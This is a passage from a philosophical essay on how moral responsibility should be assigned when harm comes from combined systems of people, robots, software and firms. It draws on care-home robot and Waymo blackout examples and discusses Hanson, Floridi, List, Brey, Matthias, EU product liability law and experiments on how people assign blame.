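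A shared record would follow each request from the car to the remote staff and back. At the moment, the city and Waymo each hold part of this information. The city's records show that a dispatcher sent the delayed ambulance at 5:14 pm and that staff called Waymo about the car in its way at 5:28 and again at 5:55. Waymo first claimed that the data on its cars' stops were confidential, then released the totals, but the city still can't see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. Without a shared record, it is also hard to work out who should be held responsible for the delay.

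In the care home, a shared record would need synchronised clocks. If the floor sensor's clock ran two minutes fast, the resident would appear to have lain down two minutes after the thud. The record should also include messages that never arrived. A phone that didn't ring can't log the call, so the robot must record that it tried to call. The record should also include the version of the house rule that was in force, since the manager may have edited the rule the next morning.

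Privacy limits how much the home should record. Audio from the bathroom would help investigators most, but few residents would want the home to keep it. The robot could instead store only the time of each alarm and its estimated probability of a fall. The home could then check whether the robot had followed its rule, but not whether the thud came from a person or a shelf falling.

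## Can the extended system as a whole be morally responsible?

A complete record of a bad night in the care home would show what the sensor, the server, the robots and the nurse each did, but not whether all of them together could be to blame. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argues that a combination of people and things can be to blame.

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, begins with Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients who are waiting for donated organs. It considers compatibility, age, waiting time, the distance between donor and recipient, and the balance among the participating countries. The rankings are meant to be both just and efficient, and most people think they achieve this better than the earlier procedures, which relied on human judgment alone. Hanson asks whether responsibility for a ranking lies only with the programmers and users, or also with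 the hardware, software and databases. His argument goes like this:

1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carries it out.
2. Nature doesn't determine what counts as a subject. Societies do, and they have done it in different ways.
3. Many acts need people and things together. A student can't look up a book in an online catalogue without the catalogue.
4. The subject of such an act is the whole combination, which Hanson calls an *extended agency*.
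5. So responsibility for the act lies with the whole combination.

He doesn't claim that Eurotransplant's computers are responsible by themselves, and he thinks doubts about machines' minds make that claim unwise for now.

To support the second step, he mentions feuds between whole families and laws that treat a corporation as an individual. These examples show that people have drawn the boundary in different places, but not that every boundary is equally good. Taking revenge on a killer's cousin is unjust even if both families accept the practice.

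### Taking away the toy

An obvious objection is that nobody punishes the computers when something goes wrong. Hanson has three answers:

- Punishment comes after a judgment of responsibility, so it can't be a test for one. Criminal trials often decide guilt in one phase and the sentence in another.
- People also reward and punish those they don't hold responsible, such as laboratory rats, pets and small children.
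- Some punishments break up a combination. A court suspends a reckless driver's licence, and a parent takes a toy away from a child who keeps hitting things with it. Hanson says that such a punishment ends an "offending relationship".

The second answer weakens the third. If we can punish a rat that isn't responsible, we can also break up a combination that isn't responsible. Heersmink finds the point about relationships valuable but notes that only the driver suffers. The care home could still use the idea by keeping the robot away from bathrooms after a bad intrusion, without first deciding that they deserved to be separated.

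### The victim was necessary too

Suppose one person lures a man into the street and another runs him down with a car. Hanson agrees that responsibility requires knowing what one is doing and being able to choose otherwise, and that only the two people met these conditions. But he says responsibility also requires that the deed actually happen, and this deed required the car. He therefore attributes responsibility to the people and the car together. By the same reasoning, when two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well, the credit belongs to the people and the rope together.

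He had made an earlier version of the case in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), where he treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Giere replied in the same journal issue, arguing in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008) that even if we judge morality by consequences, an object doesn't become morally responsible just because the outcome couldn't have happened without it.

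The 2009 version seems to avoid this objection, because it assigns responsibility to the whole and not to the car. But Hanson still uses causal necessity to decide what belongs to the whole, and this includes too much. The killing required a victim as well as a car. If everything the deed required shares the responsibility, the victim is partly responsible for his own murder, and the toddler deserves some credit for the rescue. Hanson could reply that the whole includes only what the killers used or controlled. But then his argument rests on control, which the killers have and the car does not. We think Giere has the stronger argument.

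Hanson has two further arguments, which don't depend on the car, and one concerns degrees of responsibility. A girl has more responsibility when she drives a car than when she rides a bicycle, and vastly more if she later becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. She is equally careful each time, so Hanson says the difference must lie in what she is combined with. A simpler explanation is that more can go wrong. A babysitter has more responsibility with three children than with one, even though the children aren't part of the babysitter.

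The other argument concerns systems that learn. Hanson describes Tierra, a simulation of evolution that began with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites appeared, then immune hosts, then parasites that overcame the immunity, and the biologist who designed the simulation could not predict any of this. Hanson thinks that if Eurotransplant learned in this way, eventually nobody would be able to separate the machines' contributions from the people's, and we would have to hold the whole system responsible. He points out that we already treat a person as a whole, without working out how much of an act came from genes, upbringing or a passing impulse.

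We can ask a person to explain an act, and she can answer for all of it. A system of staff, software and data doesn't gain that ability just because its parts are hard to separate. If we can't tell who contributed what, we may not know whom to blame, but that doesn't make the system as a whole a candidate for blame.

### Robot, fleet or building?

Before asking whether a system is responsible, we need to know whether it is an agent at all. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a low bar, with three requirements:

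- *interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- *autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these requirements depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that we choose to observe. Suppose the home's server revises the bathroom rule every night in light of the day's mistakes, and sends the new version to every robot. All the systems in this table are interactive, because they react to a thud, and autonomous, because they start their rounds unprompted. They differ in adaptability:

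| What we observe | Is it adaptable? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, for one shift | No, its rule stays the same | No |
| One robot, for a month, with the server out of view | Yes, its rule appears to change by itself | Yes |
| All the robots and the server, for a month | Yes, the server revises the rule | Yes, the fleet is |
| The same fleet, with the server's code in view | No, the revisions follow a fixed procedure | No |
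| The building and its staff, for a month | Yes, the manager can replace the procedure | Yes, the building is |

Nothing in the home changes from one row to the next.

Floridi and Sanders define a morally good agent as one whose actions all respect some threshold, and an evil agent as one that violates it at least once. The building's threshold might be that help reaches every fallen resident within five minutes, and each robot's might be that it calls a nurse within ten seconds of an alarm. Every robot could then meet its threshold on a night when the building fails to meet its own. "Evil" is a strong word for a building where help was late once, but judging the building separately from the robots is useful.

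This supports only half of claim (c), that moral evaluation or responsibility belongs to the larger system. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility, and their moral agents need no free will or mental states. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also discusses whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

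It would be worrying if the answer depended on the level at which the system is described, because the manufacturer could then call the building the agent, the home could call the fleet the agent, and each would have an excuse. The home should choose a level for a practical reason, such as identifying a change that would prevent the next failure, and shouldn't treat that choice as evidence of who is to blame.

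### Companies as artificial intelligence

The philosopher Christian List sets a higher bar, building on his earlier work with Philip Pettit. According to List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent needs:

1. states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs;
2. states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its desires or goals;
3. the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

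List argues that companies, courts and states can meet these conditions, because social scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents with goals. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't qualify. Workers on strike act together, but that alone doesn't make them a group agent. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is people instead of electronics.

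A group agent's beliefs may differ from its members'. When the three machines in the care home voted on the conditions for entry, the result was that the robot should enter, although two of them had concluded that it should stay out. List and Pettit use such results to argue that a group's attitudes aren't always a simple function of its members' attitudes on the same question. Machines that regularly pooled their judgments could therefore have attitudes as a group.

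The company that runs the care home is a good candidate for moral responsibility because it keeps records, sets budgets, cuts the night staff when costs rise, and goes on pursuing the same goals when a manager leaves. The group made up of the sensor, server, robots and nurse at the bathroom door is a weaker candidate. The robot's estimates, the house rule and the nurse's concern for the resident explain what happened, and adding a belief held by the whole group explains nothing more.

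Being an agent still isn't enough for responsibility. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have made up the shortfall. But he warns against concluding that something is responsible just because blaming it would fill a gap, since a hurricane can also cause enormous damage and leave nobody to blame.

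List tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, could qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents, or if someone else has taken on the liability. A comment, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the first option is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

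The comparison with companies is also limited. A company can consider a moral complaint because it has people who can understand the complaint and change the company's policy. A network of robots could meet all three conditions for intentional agency even if nothing in it understood why a resident was upset.

### Does an agent need a centre?

Heersmink defines an agent as something that can form intentions and carry them out. By this definition, Otto and his notebook form one agent, because Otto carries out his own intentions through a tool he no longer has to think about. A scientific laboratory with nobody at its centre doesn't qualify as an agent.

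On this view, tight integration lets someone who already has intentions act through something else, but it doesn't create agency. Heersmink denies that artefacts have intentions, so connecting a robot closely to a floor sensor wouldn't produce an agent. But if a nurse steered the robot from her office and became so used to it that she stopped noticing the controls, she and the robot could be an extended agent until she switched it to automatic.

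Heersmink is right that many loosely connected systems aren't agents, but this may not be because they lack a central controller. A company can divide control among a board, several managers and a safety committee, and still adopt a goal and stick to it. To do so, it needs a way to settle on a goal, notice when its parts depart from it, and correct them. Either a single person or a board that follows a procedure can do this. The group at the bathroom door has no such person or procedure.

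### Looking for the agency first

Levy (2018), in *Socializing Responsibility*, proposes starting with the agency and then finding out what has it, whereas philosophers usually pick out a person and then ask whether she was responsible. He borrows John Martin Fischer's standard, under which responsibility requires a process that can recognise a wide enough range of reasons to act differently and would act on such a reason in at least one possible situation.

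Levy applies this to a thought experiment by Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum into murdering Ms White. In Levy's version, each scientist responds to only a small part of the information, so none of them can grasp what they are helping to bring about. Neither Plum nor any of the scientists would then meet the standard alone, but the system they form might. In that case the system would be blameworthy, although none of its members would be.

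The bathroom door case has some of the same structure. The evidence is spread among the second robot, the nurse and the floor sensor, and changing what any one of them contributes could change what the group does. This is a better argument than Hanson's for treating the group as an agent, because it depends on how the parts respond to reasons, not just on whether they were necessary.

Even so, there would be no way to hold the group to account. Levy mentions fining a collective, demanding an apology from it, refusing to cooperate with it and dissolving it. All of these could work on the company that runs the home. The group at the door has no money and no spokesperson, and it dissolves by itself once the resident is safe. Levy admits that some collective agents may be fleeting, and compares blaming them to blaming someone who has died. But unlike the group at the door, the dead person could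 have answered for what she did while she was alive.

Levy suspects that few real combinations meet the standard. (He also doubts that anyone is ever morally responsible, but sets that view aside in this chapter.) His most useful point for the care home is that individuals aren't guilty just because no collective is responsible. Until the mid-1980s, doctors didn't treat peptic ulcers with antibiotics, because nobody had yet established that bacteria caused them. Their patients suffered harm that antibiotics could have prevented, but the doctors had followed what they justifiably took to be medical knowledge. If the home's software never passed an alarm on to the nurse, and she had no reason to suspect this, she is blameless whether or not anything else is to blame.

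Cash (2010), in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, considers whether extended entities could bear responsibility alongside individuals or in their place. He draws on feminist philosophers who argue that a person's autonomy depends on relationships and social norms, which can support or undermine it. He concludes that thinking and responsibility are fundamentally communal, and that individual responsibility derives from this as a special case.

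Where an ability came from doesn't settle who is responsible for using it. The nurse can still be responsible for what she does, even though other people taught her to take responsibility and she needs their support to do her job well. Similarly, someone who lies is responsible for the lie even though she learned the language from her community. It is also safer to treat the home's responsibility as an addition to the nurse's than as a replacement for it, because otherwise a careless nurse could escape blame by working for a badly run home.

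### A person at the centre

The philosophers Pii Telakivi, Tomi Kokkonen, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä look at people who use *AI-extenders*, which are AI devices that carry out part of their user's thinking. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, treat someone as a moral agent if that person can:

1. make free choices;
2. deliberate about what to do in light of moral reasons;
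3. be moved to act on that deliberation, and be able to do so.

They then imagine devices that affect each of these abilities. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour where he previously wasn't. Reko uses an app to organise his busy life, until his choices come from the app and he no longer controls them, which undermines his moral agency in that area.

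Telakivi and colleagues notice that we readily call Riku and his helmet together a moral agent, but describe Reko as a moral agent whom the app is holding back. They think this asymmetry can be justified, because whatever provides the abilities that make someone a moral agent belongs to that agent. A care company could use the same asymmetry to its advantage, counting the robot as part of its own good care when a rescue goes well and as another firm's faulty product when the robot leaves a woman on the floor.

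They also distinguish an extended agent, written A[E], from a collective one, written A+E. In A[E], the device E isn't autonomous and works as part of the person A. In A+E, two agents work together. An earpiece that tells a nurse when a resident sounds frightened could form an A[E] with her, while a care robot that does its own rounds is more like a colleague. Telakivi and colleagues give a delivery robot as an example of an autonomous system that isn't an extender. Philosophers are still debating whether a group made up of people and machines can be blameworthy, and David Storrs-Fox opened a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, with a talk on that question.

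Every A[E] has a human being at its centre, but an extended robot doesn't have to. Riku could already choose freely and wanted to treat people well, and the helmet supplied one missing ability. A floor sensor can also supply something a robot lacks, but if the robot can't make free choices or care about moral reasons, a sensor won't give it those abilities.

### Judging the arrangement without blaming it

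Philip Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) offers a way to recognize the moral role of the whole system without treating it as an agent. Brey reserves "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that we expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. He agrees with Latour that speed bumps and seat-belt warnings have a moral role, but thinks calling them agents hides an important difference. We can argue with a driver, but we can only build, redesign or remove a speed bump.

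His alternative, *structural ethics*, aims to find out how an arrangement produces good or bad outcomes, evaluate it, and recommend a better one. For instance, checking whether a camera system protects privacy requires examining the hardware and software, the operators, their rules, and who can get into the room with the recordings. Any part that influences a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour is a *moral factor*. It is positive or negative relative to a particular principle, and it can be intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor for safe driving, a pothole that makes drivers slow down is an accidental positive one, and oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative one.

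In the care home, the same part can be positive for one principle and negative for another:

| Part | Getting help to a resident who has fallen | Protecting residents' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor sensor | Positive, intentional | Slightly negative, accidental, since it leads to a few needless entries |
| Raised sill | Negative, accidental | Positive, intentional |
| Loose shelf above the basin | No effect | Negative, accidental, since its fall can trigger both alarms |
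| Night nurse | Positive, intentional | Positive, intentional, since she can tell the robot to stay out |

The home can act on this table by screwing the shelf to the wall, without deciding whether the shelf is to blame. The table doesn't show how much privacy is worth giving up for faster help.

Brey's contrast between redesign and argument is less sharp for robots that run on language models, because such a robot may change its plan when someone gives it a reason. Brey anticipated machines with some ability to make moral decisions and suggested calling them "quasi-moral agents". He doubts that they could be fully responsible, since they have no free will and can't feel blame. A robot that changes its plan when the nurse objects is easier to work with than a speed bump, but it doesn't suffer when she objects.

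Structural ethics suits the group at the bathroom door, because we can evaluate and improve that group but can't hold it to account. It fits the company that runs the home less well. Brey treats an organisation as a network, or as one component of a larger network, and when artefacts are involved he assigns responsibility only to human beings. If List is right, the company itself can also be at fault, and Brey's account leaves this out. A family whose mother lay on the floor for an hour can write to the company, which can investigate, apologise, pay compensation and change the rule, even if everyone who worked there that night has since left.

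## How should responsibility be divided among the parts and people?

A care company that receives such a letter can answer that it didn't make the floor sensor, write the robot's software or run the phone network. The firms that did those things and the nurse may all have done their jobs properly. The family could then get an apology without finding anyone who was at fault.

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With ordinary products, the maker transfers control to the user through the instructions, which may be unwritten. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house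 down with a candle that works normally, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adapting to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. In another case, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are inevitable however well the programmers do their work. Matthias thinks that we can't do without these machines and therefore have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

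The lift's maker still controlled some things. It chose to sell a lift that experiments on its passengers, and it could have capped waits at five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Yet a maker that sells without such a warning is often responsible for the kinds of harm it could expect, even if it couldn't predict the details.

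Other philosophers question how the gap arises. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, traces the worry to a habit of treating automated systems as independent agents. Köhler argues that today's AI is an instrument, not a collaborator. If so, we can ask who was using it. But an instrument normally has one user, and several people and firms contributed to the decision about the bathroom door.

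Spreading a decision in this way can leave a gap in responsibility even when nothing in the system learns. Suppose the software supplier updates the care home's server at midnight, when few people need it, and the manager moves the night nurse's break to midnight, when most residents are asleep. Either change alone would be harmless. On the first night that they coincide, a resident falls at ten past twelve, and no alarm reaches anyone for twenty minutes. The supplier and the manager each controlled what they did, but neither knew that the other's change made it dangerous.

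The encyclopedia article *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that complexity also makes it harder to work out who is responsible. That problem is separate from whether anyone is responsible at all. Even if a good shared log showed within minutes that the update and the break had coincided, there could still be nobody to blame.

### Harmless acts with a harmful result

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes a way to assign responsibility in cases like this. He calls the outcome a *distributed moral action*, meaning a good or bad outcome that many interactions produce together although each of them is morally neutral. He thinks ethics has neglected such outcomes because it concentrates on intentions, and intentions don't carry over from causes to effects:

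- *With one person:* Alice means to bring about *a*, and *a* causes *b*. It doesn't follow that she means to bring about *b*.
- *With several people:* Alice means to bring about *a*, Bob means to bring about *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It doesn't follow that Alice and Bob mean to bring about *C*.

The supplier meant to update a server and the manager meant to give the nurse a break, but neither meant to leave a woman on the floor. If responsibility required intention, nobody would be responsible for leaving her there.

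This picture of ordinary ethics is a little too narrow, since most of us also blame people for being careless. The supplier might have been careless not to ask who would be on duty. But carelessness won't cover every case, because sometimes no reasonable person would have thought to ask.

Floridi therefore starts with whoever the outcome affects. He illustrates this with a simple machine, something like a vending machine, with four states, one of which he defines as bad, two as neutral and one as good. An observer who saw only the states could tell when things had got worse without knowing who had pressed which button or why. Similarly, we know that things went badly for the resident before we know anything about the update.

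He then pictures the people and machines involved as a neural network. Past events and earlier choices are the input, the agents are the nodes in the middle, and the outcome is the output. Engineers train a neural network by *back propagation*, which sends the error in the output backwards and adjusts the links that produced it. Floridi wants to send responsibility back through a group of agents in a similar way, using laws, codes of conduct and incentives to make the adjustments:

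1. Identify the distributed moral action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, unless there is a reason for an exception.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

The third step resembles *strict liability*, under which the keeper of an animal or the maker of a defective product may have to pay for the harm it does even if nobody proves fault. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it took no part. Floridi insists that the responsibility remains "theirs", meaning the agents', and not "its", meaning the network's, whereas Hanson claims that the whole combination is responsible. In the care home, the supplier and the manager would each be fully responsible, which is possible because this kind of responsibility isn't a fixed amount that they have to split.

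The rule works best if everyone knows about it beforehand, and knows that everyone else does. A supplier and a manager who both expected to be held responsible for a missed alarm would have a reason to compare their schedules, which might prevent the accident.

Floridi includes in the network only agents that meet the three requirements he and Sanders set for agency. The home's floor sensor is excluded because it isn't adaptable, but the person who installed it is included. A robot that learns from its mistakes might qualify. Floridi's aim is to improve the outcome, and engineers can retrain a robot, so there is a reason to make it as responsible as the manager, even if that sounds odd.

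The neural network is not a good model for the third step, however. A small network might have the output *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where each *x* is an input and each *w* is the strength of a link. If the desired output is *t* and the error is ½(*y* − *t*)², back propagation changes each *w*ᵢ in proportion to (*y* − *t*)*x*ᵢ. With *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.1, the first link gets ten times as much correction as the second. Back propagation gives each link its own share of the correction, whereas Floridi's default holds all the agents equally responsible, so much depends on when he allows exceptions.

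### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi explains the exceptions with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, not just the newcomer, because any of them could easily end the violation.

The other ruling, from 1931, concerns boats on the river Merwede, where up to three were allowed to moor side by side outside the harbours. Someone moored a fourth boat next to three others. The fourth boat broke the limit only because the other three were there, just as the third cyclist did only because of the pair. But the court held only the person who moored the fourth boat responsible, because those in charge of the other three would have found it much harder to end the violation.

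Floridi also considers cases in between. Suppose two cyclists are chained together and riding to a locksmith when a third joins them. The chained cyclists can't leave the group, so they should have less responsibility. More generally, he suggests making responsibility proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the bad outcome.

The San Francisco blackout, which left hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled for a time, is a harder case for this test. Waymo, the electricity utility (PG&E) and the city all contributed to the blocked junctions, and their chances to prevent or clear them differed:

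| | Before the blackout | Once cars were stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Test the fleet against a surge in requests, or limit how long a car waits | Add staff, or suspend the service sooner |
| PG&E | Try to prevent a substation fire | Restore power, which took hours |
| The city | Fit more signals with backup power | Direct traffic and move cars one at a time |

Going by the right-hand column, Waymo looks like the owner of the fourth boat. Neither PG&E nor the city could answer the cars' requests for confirmation. PG&E may bear a great deal of responsibility for the blackout, but the stalled cars are a separate outcome.

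The left-hand column is less clear. A cyclist can brake until the last second, so the court could look at that moment alone. In a large system, the easy chances to prevent harm have often passed by the time anyone sees it, so we have to ask what each party could have done earlier. The answer should also depend on what each party could foresee. Waymo knew that its cars might wait for an answer at a dark signal, while the utility had much less reason to think about it.

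Floridi's default has a practical advantage because each party has to show why it should be an exception. If Waymo had been presumed fully responsible, it would have had more reason to release its ratio of remote staff to cars, at least if the ratio helped its case.

### Is it fair?

An obvious objection to Floridi's view is that it would hold people responsible for outcomes they neither intended nor could have prevented. He accepts that this is sometimes unfair, and calls such cases tragic. He draws on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thought people can be responsible for the results of their actions even when those results are bad luck. In other cases, Floridi says, advance warning makes up for much of the unfairness, as with the cyclists, who know the rule and can act on it.

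Warning helps only those in a position to act on it. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral proposal, or resign over it, more easily than a young employee can. In the care home, the night nurse can hardly refuse the break the manager gives her. She contributed to the missed alarm by taking the break, so the default makes her fully responsible. The reasoning about the boats should excuse her, and the home ought to say so in its rules so that she doesn't have to argue the point after an accident.

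Floridi also considers whether anyone could apply his scheme. He argues that we already use a crude version when we blame presidents, generals and chief executives for their subordinates' mistakes, and that spreading responsibility across everyone relevant would be more precise.

Excess caution worries him more. A careful cyclist might stop riding with a friend in case a third person joined them, while a reckless one could force others to leave by riding up beside them. Some people might refuse to take part in anything shared. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose four firms want to run a care system together. Each would gain £600, and there is a 1% chance of an accident that does £100,000 of harm.

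- The expected harm is £1,000, which is less than the total gain of £2,400, so the system looks worthwhile if it can compensate anyone it injures.
- If every firm has to pay for the whole harm, each expects to lose £1,000 to gain £600, and they all pull out.
- If they share a single payment equally, each expects to lose £250, and they all stay.

Floridi suggests incentives, comparable to insurance, for taking reasonable risks. He could also point out that moral responsibility needn't involve paying. If each firm only had to explain itself and help prevent another accident, responsibility would cost much less and deter fewer firms.

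### What the law counts as part of a product

Legal systems often avoid this overpayment by letting a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, but only once. The party that pays can then seek contributions from the others. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets victims claim this way.

The directive also treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If a defect in the service makes the product unsafe, the manufacturer can be liable, provided that it supplied the service or agreed to its connection. The service's provider can be liable too. So if the care robot's maker arranged for a remote server to hold the house rule, a fault in that server could count as a defect in the robot. The server would legally be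 part of the product, and a court wouldn't have to decide where the robot's reasoning takes place.

An internet connection doesn't count as a component of this kind. But the directive's explanatory text says that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its connection. The manufacturer therefore has the duty to provide a fallback, since it can build one in, and the phone company doesn't. The directive doesn't cover the manager's staffing decisions or a nurse's mistakes. A family would normally have to rely on other law for those, usually by showing that someone was negligent.

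### Giving the robot a share

The directive assigns liability only to people and companies, but some researchers want to give the machine a kind of responsibility too. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots*, call it *functional responsibility*. They regard moral responsibility as a way of regulating behaviour, which makes sense for any agent that can perform a task and assess the result. A care robot could be functionally responsible for checking closed doors, reporting when it can't contact anyone, and changing its behaviour after an error. It would be part of a network of responsibility that includes designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users, whose own responsibilities would not shrink.

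Critics object that blaming or punishing a machine is pointless. In reply, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü point to organisations that do dangerous work safely, such as those in aviation. When something goes wrong, people in these organisations look for the cause before asking who made a mistake, and they encourage staff to report errors. Punishment is only a means to safety, so engineers should reprogram an unsafe robot if that would make it safe.

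This is a good way to prevent the next accident, but it doesn't deal with what the home owes the woman who has already had one. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü say that work in modern systems involves so many people that it is generally impossible to blame just one of them. Even if so, several people or firms could still owe her something. It might also be clearer to say that the robot has a job and its owner answers for how well it does that job.

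The business-ethics idea of *accountability clusters* offers a rough guide to how many people the network should include, based on how much of the moral decision the machine makes and how serious the harm could be. For a smart heating system, the designer's professional standards may be enough. As the machine makes more of the decision or the potential harm grows, the cluster keeps the designer and adds the organisation that uses the machine, then industry bodies, governments and, in cases such as military robots, international institutions. The clusters help to list who should answer, but not to divide responsibility among them.

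Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, makes a stronger claim for robots. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent is one that meets the standard behind our practices of praise and blame.
2. Those practices can assess only behaviour, because we can't observe anyone's reasons.
3. The standard behind them is therefore the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms.
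4. A robot that had this capacity would be a morally responsible agent.

Gogoshin leaves open whether engineers can build such a robot, and accepts that it might never be appropriate to blame one, because a robot can't feel guilt and people could use it as a scapegoat. To keep the conclusion, Gogoshin separates being a responsible agent from being a suitable target for active blame.

The second step understates how much we know. We ask people for their reasons and compare their answers with their messages and with what they did on other occasions. Gogoshin replies that people often make up their reasons afterwards and that we rarely ask unless something has gone wrong. That makes our judgments fallible, but we still respond differently to a nurse who ignored an alarm because she was helping another resident than to one who was watching television.

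The third step has an awkward result when applied to people. Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them reliably. By this standard, the worst offenders would not be responsible agents.

A robot that depends on its surroundings would also have to count as a responsible agent in some rooms but not in others. It might reliably help residents who fall in bathrooms that have a floor sensor, but fail to help in those without one. It makes more sense to hold the home responsible for sending it into rooms where it can't do the job.

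### Supervision and missing information

Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, argues that when people and robots share a task, they are responsible for each other's actions only if each supervises the other. He applies Floridi's approach to a car that a person and an AI system drive together. Each may act sensibly, and the car may still hit a pedestrian because the person misread what the system was doing. Cañas would then blame the design of their interaction.

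People are poor at this sort of supervision. Cañas cites interviews in which nearly all of 12 experts on how people work with machines named this as the main problem with automation. He also describes an experiment on alarms in automated cars. Some drivers had to take over as soon as the alarm sounded, while others had to watch the car correct itself and press a button to show whether it was doing the right thing. The drivers who took over responded faster and made fewer mistakes.

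For the care home, this suggests that a nurse who approves each robot's entry from a screen may be supervising in name only. She would have more control if the robot called her to take over. But responsibility should depend on how much supervision each person owed and could realistically give, not only on how much they gave, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility by not supervising.

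Responsibility also depends on what people know. *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription* (2016) considers joint agents, such as a person working with a semi-autonomous robot, and people who act at an "epistemic disadvantage". A nurse would be at such a disadvantage if the robot told her that the chance of a fall was only 0.17 but not that the floor sensor was dead. She may reasonably decide to finish what she is doing. The designer who left out the warning is more responsible than she is, even though she made the last decision.

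### How people actually assign blame

Experiments suggest that people may not judge her so kindly. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some versions a person drove and a machine could override them, and in others a machine drove and a person could override it. The main analysis covered 786, 382 and 586 participants in the three experiments, and each participant rated both drivers.

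When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the other would have missed, people blamed that driver much more. It made no significant difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. The pattern changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. These are the approximate ratings from the second experiment, where higher numbers mean more blame:

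| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human can override | 60 | 70 |
| Human drives, machine can override | 49 | 73 |
| Machine drives alone | 76 | Not driving |

The machine was rated 16 points lower when a human backup had also failed than when it drove alone, although it made the same mistake in both cases. The machine's ratings combine the car and the company that made it, and all the ratings combine blame with causal responsibility.

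In the first experiment, the main machine driver got a blame rating of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a person. Two drivers failed in both cases, which counts against the explanation that people simply divided the blame between two drivers. People also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, so it may not occur in every kind of accident.

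These results show how people assign blame, not how they should. By the reasoning in the Dutch rulings, a human's failure to step in shouldn't reduce the manufacturer's responsibility, because that failure doesn't make the machine any harder to fix. People also partly blamed the occupants of fully autonomous cars, who had no part in the driving. A passenger who couldn't have stopped the car was less able to prevent harm than the owners of the three moored boats.

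Awad and colleagues worry that juries will go too easy on the makers of partly automated cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. Similarly, if a robot and a nurse in the care home both miss a fall, the family, and perhaps the manager, will tend to blame the nurse. An investigator could reduce this bias by assessing the robot's part in the accident before learning what the nurse did.

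### Which robot do people stop trusting?

Blame gets more complicated when a robot's personality isn't tied to one body. Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) proposed that people trust a robot's body and its identity separately, and tested this online with 210 people. Bejarano and Williams repeated the experiment in 2024 with 189 people, and describe both studies in *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*.

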